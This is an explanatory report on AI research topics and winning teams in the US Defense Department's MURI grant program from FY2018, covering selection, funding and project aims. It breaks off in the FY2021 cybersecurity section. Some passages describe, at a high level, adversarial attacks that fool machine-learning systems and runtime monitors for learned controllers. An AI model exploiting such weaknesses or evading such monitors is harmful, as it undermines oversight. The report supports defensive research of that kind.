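# AI topics and awards in the US Defense Department's MURI program, fiscal years 2018 to 2026

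## What is a MURI award, and how are topics and winners chosen?

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US Department of Defense grant program that began in 1985. It pays teams of university researchers to work for up to five years on scientific questions that the military's research offices set. The Army Research Office (ARO), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) sponsor the program jointly. Many of the questions are in physics, chemistry, materials science or biology, and some concern artificial intelligence.

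A traditional grant from the Department's basic research budget goes to a single investigator for three years. A MURI grant is larger, lasts longer, and goes to a team from more than one discipline, usually across several universities. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense department awards $169 million in university research funding* says that researchers from different fields should make faster progress by working together on one carefully chosen question. The laboratory credits the program with past results including microcontact printing, a way of making very small structures, and compact, low-power vision systems that combine algorithms with sensors.

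The Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since 2025, so sources on the MURI program use both names. The funding notice for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026, the US government's budget year from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026) came out in March 2025 under the old name. The new name appears in the Department of War's *The War Department Announces First Round of FY 2026 APFIT Projects*, which is about money for small businesses, and in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Department of War (DoW) Defense University Research Instrumentation*, the notice for a sister program that buys research equipment for universities. Some older announcements are now on the war.gov website with the old name still in the text. The three sponsoring offices have not changed.

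### What "basic research" means here

MURI money comes from a budget line that Congress reserves for basic research, which the Department of Defense defines in its FY2026 notice as systematic study of fundamental phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The definition also ties the work to long-term national security needs. Proposals for applied research, which develops useful devices, systems and methods, or designs and improves prototypes, are not eligible. For example, a plan to build a better drone would be ineligible, but a plan to find out why a drone's learned controller breaks down in unfamiliar weather could qualify.

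The work is also unclassified, so teams can publish what they find. Under a 2010 Pentagon memorandum, the Department does not restrict how universities conduct or report unclassified research of this type unless a law, regulation or executive order requires it.

### One cycle, from notice to grant

Each cycle starts with a funding notice that lists the year's topics and invites proposals. The offices posted the FY2026 notice on 5 March 2025 and amended it on 24 March, according to the Army Research Office's entry on the government's grants website, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025). The notice listed 22 topics, with five from the Air Force office, eight from the Army's and nine from the Navy's. Each topic has a description and a topic chief, the official responsible for it at the sponsoring office. The descriptions give applicants a frame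 of reference but let them choose their own approach.

Topics can also come from outside the three offices. The Office of the Secretary of Defense added a topic on "cyber eco-systems with autonomous intelligence" to an earlier notice, N00014-20-S-F003. Applicants submitted their proposals for it through the Air Force.

Teams that wanted to compete in FY2026 could first send a white paper by 2 May 2025. This is an outline of at most four pages covering the research problem, the approach, the possible value to the Department, the team and the cost. The topic chief, alone or with a panel, reads the white papers and encourages or discourages a full proposal from each team. Occasionally, a topic chief also suggests that a team change its membership. The replies, which the Department planned to send by 13 June, are only advice. Under the FY2018 notice, the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year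 (FY) 2018 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, any team could submit a full proposal, even if it had been discouraged or had never sent a white paper.

Full proposals for FY2026, with a technical part of up to 25 pages, were due on 5 September 2025. The notice's cover and timetable both give this date, though another page gives 22 August. The Department expected to notify winners in January 2026 and start the grants on 1 May.

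Government scientists, led by the topic chief, evaluate the technical side of each proposal, and business staff examine the costs. Outside experts may advise them after signing a non-disclosure agreement, but only government personnel decide. The Department of Defense set out seven criteria for FY2026:

- the scientific and technical merit of the work
- its potential to advance fundamental understanding of the topic
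- its relevance to the Department's mission
- the qualifications and availability of the investigators
- the facilities
- the team's links with others doing related work, such as military laboratories and companies
- whether the cost is realistic

So a proposal must be basic research and must also matter to the military. Its military relevance comes from its subject and possible later use, and the team does not have to deliver anything usable.

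The panels' findings go to senior officials, who recommend which proposals to fund. A recommendation does not guarantee an award, because grants staff still check the costs, the university's record and whether funds are available. The Department also runs a security review of the people who would lead or substantially shape the research, and applicants must disclose all their other current and pending research support.

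The Department may leave a topic unfunded, fund more than one team on a topic, or fund only part of a proposal. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), a news site's version of the official release, reports 20 awards for FY2026. The notice listed 22 topics, so at least two must have ended without a winner. In FY2024, two teams, one led by the University of Maryland and the other by Yale, won grants under a single Navy topic on how disorder can help oscillating systems synchronize.

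The topics are a delayed sign of what the military wants from AI, because each reflects what an office wanted to know well over a year before the research began. Under the FY2026 schedule, almost 14 months separated the posting of the topics from the first day of work, and the offices wrote them earlier still. The actual wait may have been longer, since the Department announced the winners on 29 October 2026, almost 20 months after it posted the notice. Teams can learn of their success before the public does, however, so the announcement date does not show the exact delay. Because a grant can run for five years, a team may still be working in 2031 on a question from early 2025. That is a long time in research on large AI models, though it may matter little for metamaterials.

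The cycles also overlap, so an office is often choosing new topics before the teams from the last round have results. For example, the Department of Defense announced the FY2024 winners on 13 March 2024 and opened the FY2025 competition six days later.

### Who may receive the money

Only US universities with degree programs in science or engineering, including the military's own universities, may apply. One university is the primary awardee, and its principal investigator (PI) is responsible for the whole project. The primary university gives the other universities part of the money as subawards.

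Companies, military laboratories, federally funded research centers and foreign institutions may join the research, but they may not receive MURI money, either directly or through a university. If such a partner needs funds, it can attach a separate proposal, which the Department may pay for from another budget. A foreign partner can also use money from its own government. Australia first provided such money in FY2018, when it funded research teams to work with two of that year's American teams, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Awards $169 million in University Research Funding* (2018). The total for a MURI grant therefore excludes any Australian government money paid to the Australian team.

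### The odds: FY2018 as an example

For FY2018 the three offices set 24 topics. White papers were due on 17 July 2017 and full proposals on 1 November. The Department received 436 white papers. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a panel narrowed the field to 100 proposals after two rounds of review, and 24 of these won awards. The Department announced the results on 5 April 2018. The winning teams came from 64 US academic institutions.

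So about one white paper in 18 led to a grant, compared with roughly one in four of the 100 proposals. The steepest cut came at the white paper stage, when a team has only an outline to show and the topic chief's opinion carries the most weight. These rates are approximate because a team could skip the white paper. The FY2026 rates were similar, with 20 awards from 451 white papers and 74 full proposals, or about one white paper in 23 and one proposal in four.

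This calculation isn't possible for every year. For FY2019, the Army Research Laboratory's *Army awards eight research grants to address complex challenges* (2019) gives only one figure, 295 "proposals received" across all three offices, with no separate count of white papers. That year's 24 awards amount to 8 percent of the 295, but it is unclear which FY2018 rate is comparable.

### How to read the money

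Announcements of MURI grants mix yearly rates, five-year totals and averages, which are easy to confuse. The Army described its FY2019 grants as typically worth $1.25 million a year for three years, with an option for two more. That comes to $3.75 million over three years, or $6.25 million with the option. The five-year figure matches the Army's total for that year of up to $50 million for eight teams, which averages up to $6.25 million each. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army awards grants to eight universities to tackle modernization challenges* (2020) gives the same terms for FY2020.

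The FY2026 notice allows up to $1.5 million a year per award, or $7.5 million over five years. The Army's entry on the grants website lists the same $7.5 million ceiling. The average FY2026 award was also $7.5 million, so most teams probably received close to the maximum.

| Fiscal year | Typical yearly rate | Five years at that rate | Average per team from announced totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, all offices | $1.25–1.5 million | $6.25–7.5 million | about $7.0 million |
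| 2019, Army only | $1.25 million | $6.25 million | up to $6.25 million |
| 2020, Army only | $1.25 million | $6.25 million | no total announced |
| 2026, all offices | up to $1.5 million | up to $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

All the five-year figures are conditional, because the Department pays in installments that depend on satisfactory progress and on the money Congress provides each year. Where a grant includes a two-year option, the government may also decline to use it, and funding then ends after three years. A $6.25 million award could therefore end up as $3.75 million.

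How much money a particular team received is harder to establish. The official record of winners is a yearly table, the selected-projects list. The Department of Defense's *FY2024 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists each project's topic, title, sponsoring office, universities and their states, and principal investigator, but not its funding or other investigators. The lead university may also change the membership of its team after the list is published, according to a footnote in the Department of Defense's *FY2023 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)*. The press releases add only totals and averages, such as the average of $7.1 million per team in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2023 Research Funding Awards*.

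Figures for single teams therefore come from the universities, some of which report the whole grant and others only their own share. If five universities divide a $7.5 million grant equally, one might correctly announce $7.5 million and another $1.5 million. The smaller figure could also be mistaken for the whole team's funding for one year, which is also $1.5 million. Partners explain in their proposals how they will divide the money, but the Department treats proposals as confidential. Where a university does not explain its figure, a number near $6.25 million or $7.5 million is probably the full grant, and a much smaller one is probably a share.

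### Which topics count as AI

The Department numbers its topics and groups them by sponsoring office but does not label any as AI, so a count of AI topics depends on who sorts them and by what rule. The rule for FY2018 onward separates core topics from borderline ones. A core AI topic is about how machines learn, reason, perceive or act on their own, or about people working with such machines. A borderline topic is about using machine learning as a tool for another science, or about a subject close to AI, such as game theory or online persuasion.

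The FY2018 notice has an example of each. Topic 24, "Self-Assessment of Proficiency for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems", is core because it concerns the machine itself and whether it can judge its own competence. Topic 7, "Network Games", is borderline. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and in a network game the decision-makers are connected in a network. AI researchers use game theory for groups of interacting programs, but it applies equally to people, companies or armies.

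A search for the words "artificial intelligence" would miss both of those titles. The Yale team that won under the FY2024 topic on oscillating systems called its project "AI-Guided Self-Organization", while the Maryland team, under the same topic, did not mention AI in its title. Judging by the titles, the Yale team uses AI as a tool for studying oscillators, which makes the work borderline at most. Other cases are closer, and a different reader could classify a few topics differently. Any total of AI topics is therefore less certain than the Department's own counts of awards and dollars.

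## Which AI topics were funded in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, and who won them?

The Department of Defense made 74 MURI awards in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, one for each topic it had announced. Ten of the topics were core AI topics and seven were borderline. Three of the FY2020 topic titles contain the words "machine learning" or "deep learning", but none of the FY2018 or FY2019 titles do.

The Department announced $169 million for FY2018 and, according to Science in Seattle's *Bing Brunton Awarded $7.5 Million MURI Grant* (2019), the same amount for FY2019. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2020 University Research Funding Awards* reports $185 million for FY2020. The offices' usual rates account for both $169 million totals, which suggests the repeated figure is not a copying error. Navy and Air Force topics generally offered up to $1.5 million a year for five years, and Army topics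 up to $1.25 million a year.

| Fiscal year | Awards | Army teams at $6.25 million | Navy and Air Force teams at $7.5 million | Sum | Announced total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 8 | 16 | $170 million | $169 million |
| 2019 | 24 | 8 | 16 | $170 million | $169 million |
| 2020 | 26 | 8 | 18 | $185 million | $185 million |

The universities' figures fit these rates. The University of Missouri's *Department of Defense awards pair of Mizzou researchers separate grants* (2019) reports awards of up to $6.25 million for an Army chemistry team and up to $7.5 million for an Air Force team studying explosives. Science in Seattle reports $7.5 million for Bingni Brunton's Air Force project on flight control, one of the core AI projects. The sponsoring office's rate is the best guide to the size of the other AI teams' awards.

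### Fiscal year 2018: machines that act in the world

The Department of Defense's *FY2018 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists 24 projects, six of which fall under core or borderline AI topics.

| Project | Topic | Office | Lead university and PI | Partners | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science of Embodied Innovation, Learning and Control | 5. Embodied Learning and Control | ARO | University of Pennsylvania, Daniel Koditschek | UC Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, Illinois | Core |
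| Verifiable, Control-Oriented Learning On The Fly | 9. Physically Viable Learning for Control of Autonomous Dynamical Systems | AFOSR | University of Texas at Austin, Ufuk Topcu | Princeton, Northeastern | Core |
| Generating Documents that are Consistent with a Knowledge Base | 19. Automated Technical Document Comprehension | ONR | George Mason University, Sushil Jajodia | Dartmouth, Maryland, Washington | Core |
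| SUCCESS | 24. Self-Assessment of Proficiency for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems | ONR | Carnegie Mellon University, Aaron Steinfeld | Brigham Young, Tufts, UMass Lowell | Core |
| Multiscale Network Games of Collusion and Competition | 7. Network Games | ARO | University of Michigan, Mingyan Liu | Southern California, Vanderbilt, UCLA | Borderline |
| Innovations in Mean-Field Game Theory for Scalable Computation and Diverse Applications | 15. Advanced Mean-Field Game Theory for Complex Physical & Socio-Economical Systems | AFOSR | UCLA, Stan Osher | Maryland, Houston, Princeton | Borderline |

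The Air Force's topic on learning for control dealt with machines that change abruptly while running. If an autonomous aircraft loses part of a wing, for example, its controller's equations no longer describe how it flies. Many learning methods need large amounts of data to find new equations, but the aircraft may have only seconds. In the FY2018 notice, the Department of Defense therefore required a system to find a usable model before the estimated time of failure, and to keep updating that estimate as it searched.

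The Air Force office suggested using known physical laws to narrow the search. Researchers also had to give a limit on the new model's error and show which states the machine could still reach and observe. A controller could then steer away from instability even with an incomplete model. Topcu's team put "verifiable" first in its project title, which suggests it wanted guarantees about the result as well as speed.

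The Navy's topic was machines that comprehend technical documents. Jajodia's team proposed a project whose title describes almost the reverse, generating documents that agree with a knowledge base (a structured store of facts). Both tasks require a program to connect text with facts, so the topic counts as core.

Both borderline topics come from game theory. The Army's was about conflict with armed groups that live among a larger population, which may fear the group and still sympathize with its grievances. The Army wanted mathematics that could model the population as a whole and the group's members individually. Machine learning was only one of five suggested fields of expertise, which also included social science and algebra. Mean-field game theory deals with very large numbers of players by replacing the crowd with its average behavior, which makes each player's best response easier to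 compute.

### Self-assessment of proficiency

The Office of Naval Research considered it a significant shortcoming that autonomous systems could not recognize how well they were performing a task, or how well they could perform it. The Defense Department's FY2018 notice defines proficiency as the performance a system can achieve over the full range of environments, contexts, tasks and states of the system itself. This makes proficiency more like a profile than a single score. For example, a delivery robot might be reliable on dry roads and useless in mud, so an operator could learn little from its average performance about how it would do on a particular trip.

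The Navy wanted the system to assess itself before, during and after a task. It would have only estimates of the conditions beforehand, but it could use the actual conditions during the task and the completed run afterward.

Engineers already had ways for a machine to diagnose known faults, such as a dead motor. The harder case is a machine that works as designed but faces conditions its training did not cover. The Navy thought existing machine-learning methods did not solve this because they either examined the learning system's output or were part of the system, and so could share its weaknesses. For example, a vision system that mistakes a bank of fog for a wall may report high confidence in that answer if it computes its confidence from the same misread image.

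The Navy asked for methods that use all the available information about the task and surroundings. This is sensible but difficult, because a separate assessor also needs some basis for judging unfamiliar conditions and could misjudge them too.

Unusually, the topic excluded research on adapting the machine to make it more proficient. The Navy wanted only the measurement of proficiency and a good way to communicate it to people, so that they could decide what to leave to the machine. It also asked for computational models of how humans assess their own proficiency. According to the notice, people generally do this accurately despite some well-studied biases, but psychology had no detailed theory of how. The Navy was interested in how self-assessment changes as a skill becomes automatic and less conscious.

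Steinfeld's team called its project "Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success", or SUCCESS. The name pairs competence with conditions, following the Navy's definition, in which a statement about how good a machine is means little without the place and time it applies to.

### Fiscal year 2019: ideas from nervous systems

All four core topics in the Department of Defense's *FY2019 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* led to projects inspired by animals or brains.

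| Project | Topic | Office | Lead university and PI | Partners | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CyberOctopus that learns, evolves and adapts | 5. Bio-Inspired high-dimension control through models of cephalopod distributed information processing | ONR | University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Girish Chowdhary | Stanford, Northwestern | Core |
| Neuro-Autonomy | 6. Active Perception and Knowledge Exploitation in Navigation and Spatial Awareness | ONR | Boston University, Ioannis Paschalidis | MIT; in Australia, Melbourne, Macquarie, Queensland University of Technology, New South Wales | Core |
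| Neural-inspired sparse sensing and control for agile flight ($7.5 million reported) | 20. Feedback Control with Sparse Neural Signals | AFOSR | University of Washington, Bingni Brunton | Carnegie Mellon, MIT | Core |
| Brain-Inspired Networks for Multifunctional Intelligent Systems in Aerial Vehicles | 23. Neuromorphic Networks for Multifunctional Intelligent Systems | AFOSR | UCLA, Yong Chen | Stanford, UMass Amherst, Michigan, Tennessee | Core |
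| ML-SCOPE | 3. Identifying invariances for improved modeling and prediction of oceanographic phenomena | ONR | MIT, Pierre Lermusiaux | UCLA, Duke, Florida State, Miami | Borderline |
| Foundations of Decision Making with Behavioral and Computational Constraints | 16. Unified Decision Theory: From Bounded to Unbounded Rationality | ARO | MIT, Ali Jadbabaie | Cornell | Borderline |

An octopus is a useful model for robot control because much of its nervous system is in its arms, so a central brain does not have to plan every movement. Brunton's project also aims to use less central computation, in this case by using few sensors. Before the award, she co-wrote *Neural-inspired sensors enable sparse, efficient classification of spatiotemporal data* (Mohren, Daniel and colleagues, 2018), which described a way to choose a small set of sensors when collecting and processing data takes a lot of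 resources. The method was designed for data with patterns across both space and time, which earlier methods rarely exploited together.

Chen's team at UCLA planned to build neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons and the synapses that connect them. The planned circuit would process signals and learn from them at the same time, using about a thousandth of a watt. The team also wanted to connect several such circuits to networks of sensors and actuators.

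The decision-theory topic is borderline because bounded rationality (deciding with limited time, information or computing power) describes people as well as programs. The ocean project, "Machine Learning for Submesoscale Characterization, Ocean Prediction, and Exploration", uses AI as a tool for studying fairly small ocean features. The explosives team at the University of Missouri also planned to use AI to search its experimental and simulated data. But its topic was modeling energetic materials, and neither the topic nor the project title mentions AI, so it does not count even as borderline.

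The count of core topics excludes "Topology & Advanced Dynamics of Coupled Human/Machine Systems" because the funded project is medical measurement, not AI research, although the topic's name suggests research on people working with machines. The Navy gave the award to Daniel Merfeld of Ohio State University for a "System for Efficient, Accurate, and Precise Clinical Vestibular Threshold Testing". The vestibular system is the inner ear's balance sense, and a threshold test finds the smallest motion that a person can reliably detect. The human and machine in this project are a patient and a motion device. Ohio State is the only university involved.

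### Fiscal year 2020: why deep learning works, and when it fails

The three offices received 365 proposals for FY2020, according to the Army Research Laboratory, and about one in 14 won awards. Five of the 26 projects listed in the Department of Defense's *FY2020 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* fall under core or borderline AI topics.

| Project | Topic | Office | Lead university and PI | Partners | Class |
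|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning | 3. Mathematical Methods for Deep Learning | ONR | Rice University, Richard Baraniuk | Maryland, Texas A&M, Carnegie Mellon, Wisconsin–Madison, UCLA | Core |
| Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation against Adversarial Attacks | 11. Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning | ARO | University of Pennsylvania, Insup Lee | Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | Core |
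| A Multimodal Approach to Network Information Dynamics | 14. Information Exchange Network Dynamics | ARO | University of Illinois, Cedric Langbort | Stanford | Borderline |
| Toward Mathematical Intelligence and Certifiable Automated Reasoning | 15. Mathematical Intelligence: Machines with More Fundamental Capabilities | ARO | Harvard University, Arthur Jaffe | UC Santa Barbara, Johns Hopkins | Borderline |
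| Learning and Meta-Learning of Partial Differential Equations via Physics-Informed Neural Networks | 19. Machine Learning and Physics-Based Modeling and Simulation | AFOSR | Brown University, George Karniadakis | Stanford, Caltech, Utah | Borderline |

The Army's release confirms the partners of the three Army teams. The partners of the Rice and Brown teams are inferred from the order of universities in the official list, so they are slightly less certain.

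"Mathematical intelligence" is better classed as a borderline AI topic, although it looks like the clearest one of the three years. Its distant goal was a machine that reasons and produces results that are certain to be correct, but the research the Army wanted was mostly in another field. All five areas suggested in the Department of Defense's FY2020 notice concern quantum field theory or quantum computing. One is a language for describing quantum protocols and checking that they are correct.

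The topic on information exchange was about why people pass on news, including misinformation. The Army suggested measuring how new a message is by its relative entropy:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P describes the content of the incoming message and Q describes the news a person has already seen. The value is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. False stories made to change people's minds would tend to score high, but people do not share everything that is new to them. The Army therefore wanted models that also account for trust, relevance and personal values.

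Karniadakis's topic is closer to core. A physics-informed neural network learns from measurements and from a known physical equation together. In its simplest form, training reduces a combined error:

total error = mismatch with the data + λ × violation of the equation

λ sets how much weight the equation gets. Including the equation helps when experiments are expensive and data are scarce, because it rules out many answers that would fit the few measurements available. The Air Force also wanted to understand how and why neural networks give reliable predictions, mainly so that researchers could use them to model combustion, materials and other physical systems.

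### The theory of deep learning

By the time the Navy wrote its FY2020 topic, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had greatly improved object and speech recognition, but nobody could fully explain why. According to the Department of Defense notice, it was unclear which kinds of concepts a deep network can learn, and designers had no principled way to choose a network's architecture.

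It was also unclear why the usual training method works so well. Stochastic gradient descent starts with a cost function L, which measures the network's errors for a given set of weights w, the adjustable numbers inside the network. At each step the method estimates the slope of L from a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a little way downhill:

new w = old w − η × estimated slope of L

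The number η is the step size. If the cost function were bowl-shaped, going downhill would lead to the lowest point. A deep network's cost function has many valleys, and in practice going downhill often finds a good one, though such a simple method might seem likely to get stuck in a bad one.

The Navy cared about this because it expected deep learning to make decisions in safety-critical applications. Engineers checked networks by running them on labeled test data, but they could learn little from this about conditions missing from the data. According to the notice, when an agent keeps learning by itself from unlabeled data, it is "not even clear what to test the agent on".

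The Navy therefore wanted mathematical methods for designing and training networks and for predicting their behavior "with provable guarantees". Its eight suggested questions included how to match architectures to concepts, how to train faster than with stochastic gradient descent, and how to reliably estimate a network's uncertainty. Another was how to write a cost function that keeps an agent from learning behavior harmful to its user's goals, a problem that also concerns AI safety researchers. The Navy was particularly interested in networks that interpret complex activities in moving, three-dimensional scenes.

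This was a very broad program for one grant of at most $7.5 million. The Navy allowed up to eight funded faculty members, compared with six or fewer for most other topics that year, and Baraniuk assembled a team from six universities. The project title, "Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning", is just as broad. Any guarantee would depend on its assumptions, so one proved for simplified networks, or for test data that resemble the training data, might not cover a large vision system in unfamiliar surroundings, the case that worried the Navy most.

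### Learning that withstands attack

The Army's topic on adversarial machine learning addressed two known weaknesses of machine learning systems. Tiny changes to a system's input or training data can defeat it, and a change in conditions, such as bad lighting for a vision system, can make it fail even without an attacker. The Army wanted a single mathematical framework for both problems, with predictable limits on performance.

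In its FY2020 notice, the Department of Defense called the obvious remedy, collecting more data, "a non-starter" for the military and recommended learning from neuroscience instead. People cope well with dim light, misspelled words and unfamiliar situations because they use context and memory as well as the raw signal. The Army suggested theories of how children learn, adding that "adults are too complicated".

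Lee's team took up that suggestion. The PRECISE Center's *Robust Concept Learning and Lifelong Adaptation Against Adversarial Attacks*, a project description from Lee's university, sets out three lines of work:

- **Concepts.** The team would build learning systems around concepts such as shapes, causes and relations between objects. A system that recognizes a stop sign partly by its shape, for instance, should be harder to fool by changing a few pixels.
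- **Adaptation.** The system would build new concepts on earlier ones as its surroundings changed, much as a child does.
- **Verification and monitoring.** The team would check how robust the learned concepts were, and keep checking while the system ran.

The team used "adversarial" broadly, to cover deliberate tampering with images as well as dust on a camera lens, rotated pictures and the change from day to night. The term included problems both in the training data and during use. This fits the Army's wish to treat attacks and changing conditions together, but attacks are harder to handle because an attacker can search for the small change that does the most damage, while dust falls at random. A system that handles every dusty lens in a test could therefore still fail against a deliberate attack.

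The PRECISE Center acknowledges that the concept-based approach also has a weakness. A system that relies more on earlier concepts is more likely to fail if those concepts stop fitting its surroundings. Snow can hide a sign's outline, for example, and a causal rule learned in one city may be wrong in another. Monitoring during use is therefore especially important, but it is also difficult because the monitor has to judge the system while the surroundings are changing.

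## Which AI topics were funded in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and who won them?

The Department of Defense announced 88 MURI awards for fiscal years 2021 to 2023, worth $604 million in total. At least 13 went to teams working on core or borderline AI topics. The number of core topics fell from five in the FY2021 notice to two in FY2022 and one in FY2023.

The Department of Defense announced the FY2021 awards in two rounds, the main one in *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* (2021) and a smaller one later in *DoD Announces Additional Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards*. The FY2022 figures come from *DOD Announces $195 million to Fund University Research*, a version of the official release published by The EDU Ledger, a higher-education news site.

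| Fiscal year | Topics | Proposals | Teams | Total | Average per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main round | 26 | 298 | 25 | $179 million | $7.2 million |
| 2021, extra round | from the same competition | not reported | 4 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 2022 | 26 | about 340 | 28 | $195 million | $7.0 million |
| 2023 | 24 | 90, after 259 white papers | 31 | $220 million | $7.1 million |

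About one white paper in eight led to a grant in FY2023, compared with one in 18 in FY2018, because fewer teams applied and the Department made more awards.

The offices' usual rates again account for the FY2021 total. Seven Army teams at $6.25 million each and 18 Navy and Air Force teams at $7.5 million each come to $178.75 million. The four extra teams received three-year grants averaging about $830,000 a year, two thirds of the Army's usual annual rate.

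### Fiscal year 2021: four funded core topics, six teams

The Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists the main winners. The department published a second list under the same title for four additional teams, two of which won under core AI topics.

| Project | Topic | Office | Lead university and PI | Partners | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
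| Self-Supervised Scene Understanding with Object-Centric Dorso-Ventral Neural Networks | 2. A Brain-based Compositional Framework for Robust Computer Vision | ONR | UC Berkeley, Jitendra Malik | MIT, Stanford | Core |
| Control and Learning Enabled Verifiable Robust AI, or CLEVR-AI ($7.5 million reported) | 8. A Dynamics and Control Theory of Safe, Cognitive and Learning Systems | ONR | Northeastern University, Mario Sznaier | UC Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, Michigan | Core |
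| Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams | 12. Cyber Autonomy through Robust Learning and Effective Human/Bot Teaming | ARO | University of Wisconsin-Madison, Somesh Jha | Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego, Penn State; in Australia, Melbourne, Macquarie, Newcastle | Core |
| AutoCoMBOT (extra round) | 12, as above | ARO | UC San Diego, Farinaz Koushanfar | Northeastern, UC Santa Barbara | Core |
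| Rethinking Reinforcement Learning with Astrocyte-Neuron Computations | 15. Novel Mechanisms of Neuro-Glio Bio-Computation and Reinforcement Learning | ARO | MIT, Mriganka Sur | Minnesota, Caltech | Core |
| Neuro-glial dynamics for learning and decision-making (title shortened; extra round) | 15, as above | ARO | Lead uncertain, ShiNung Ching | Team: Michigan, Washington University in St. Louis, UC Riverside | Core |
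| Persuasion, Identity, & Morality in Social-Cyber Environments | 7. Narrative, Moral and Social Foundations of Social Cyber-Attack in Social Media | ONR | Carnegie Mellon University, Kathleen Carley | Southern California, SUNY Buffalo, US Military Academy | Borderline |

*Army awards grants to seven academic teams* (Bistreich-Wolfe, 2021) confirms the partners of Jha and Sur. The partners of Malik and Carley are inferred from the order of universities in the official list.

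Malik's team won an award under a topic about vision systems that build up a scene from parts, as the brain seems to. In the FY2021 notice, the Department of Defense (2020) asked how the brain combines simple visual elements into objects and keeps track of how the parts are arranged. The Navy also wanted a working system and a direct comparison with the best existing ones, focused on hard cases such as partly hidden objects, odd angles and poor light. This made the topic easier to judge than most, because the comparison would show if a brain-like design did no better than an ordinary network.

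The topic on neurons and glia dealt with the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The method had beaten human experts at chess and Go, but for many practical problems it needed too much data and computing power. Part of the difficulty is that most such programs assume a Markovian state, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next:

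P(next state | current state, action) = P(next state | entire history, action)

For this to hold, the state may have to include a lot of information. A brain can instead look up specific memories when it needs them, so it can work with a smaller state. The Army suspected that glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, play an important part in this. One type, the astrocyte, can activate hundreds of connections between neurons at once. The Army called the evidence for glia's role in learning and memory preliminary, so the biology was uncertain as well as the algorithms. The Army also planned to use the improved learning methods to choose which brain experiments to run next.

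Carley's topic was manipulation on social media by trolls, automated accounts and "cyborgs" (people who use technical means to extend their reach). It counts as a borderline AI topic because the Navy mainly wanted moral and social psychology, with computer science as a useful addition for detecting the manipulators. Its aims included helping audiences resist deception and helping authorities protect their reputations and "message audiences appropriately", so the research could serve persuasion as well as defense against it.

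Topic 10, on how organic molecules decompose, is not even a borderline AI topic. The Navy mentioned machine learning as one of several possible tools, but the term is not in the title of either the topic or the winning project.

The fifth core topic, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense added, was on cyber ecosystems with autonomous intelligence. It has no winner on either list. The Office expected AI programs from several countries to attack and defend networks without waiting for human orders. It wanted a simulation in which such programs could compete and evolve, since researchers cannot ethically run these experiments on real networks. The simulation would have been hard to build because the programs could break its rules or rearrange the network during play. The Department's announcement counts 26 topics and this was number 27, so the Office may have withdrawn it or handled it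 separately.

### CLEVR-AI: putting learning inside the control loop

Control theory is the mathematics of using feedback to keep a machine on target. A car's cruise control measures the speed, compares it with the target, adjusts the engine and measures again. Engineers can often prove that such a loop will settle and stay within safe limits.

By 2020 they had also put more complicated computations inside these loops, but their guarantees held only for a few well-understood kinds, such as convex optimization, which minimizes bowl-shaped functions. The Navy wanted to extend the guarantees to machine learning and other AI methods.

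The Navy wanted more than the common way of making a learned controller safer, which is to limit what it can do and add a monitor that steps in when something goes wrong. The PRECISE Center's FY2020 project on adversarial learning, for instance, included monitoring during use. The Navy did not want AI treated only as "a foreign entity in need of strict bounding". It asked which properties each AI method would have to guarantee so that engineers could prove properties of the whole machine. It also wanted simpler versions of AI methods that kept their performance but were easier to analyze, and safeguards against undesirable learning modeled on those in animals.

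Sznaier's team planned to build a theory combining the two fields, according to the University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer* (2021). To do so, it would reverse-engineer neural networks to see how they reach their outputs and work out when a control method should replace a learned one. The eight researchers included biologists who study electric fish, which sense their immediate surroundings with electric fields.

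Necmiye Ozay, who led the Michigan group, gave parallel parking as an example of what control theory can add. A feedforward neural network, the simplest kind, has no memory, so its action depends only on its current input:

action = f(current sensor reading)

Suppose that a car's sensors show the same view at two points in the maneuver, and that the car should go backward at one and forward at the other. The network must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong once. More training or a larger network cannot fix this. The controller needs a memory m that it updates as it goes:

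new m = g(old m, current sensor reading)

action = f(new m)

An engineer can work this out before collecting any data. Ozay expected control theory to show in the same way which network designs could do a task.

Sznaier described the goal as an AI that can guarantee that "under no conditions will humans be harmed". A proof of this, like the guarantees the Navy had sought for deep learning a year earlier, would hold only if its assumptions were true, such as that the car's cameras detect every pedestrian. The team therefore also needed physical tests, which it planned to run at Michigan's outdoor drone laboratory and its 32-acre test site for automated vehicles.

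Michigan's share was $900,000, or 12 percent of the $7.5 million grant. An equal split among the four universities would have given it just over twice as much.

### Two teams on people and bots in cybersecurity

The Army expected autonomous programs to take over many cybersecurity tasks within about ten years. Programs in a Pentagon contest had already found and patched flaws in their own software. But engineers tested such systems mostly before deploying them, and few of their techniques could help a system recover after an attacker broke in.

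The Army asked for advances in three areas:

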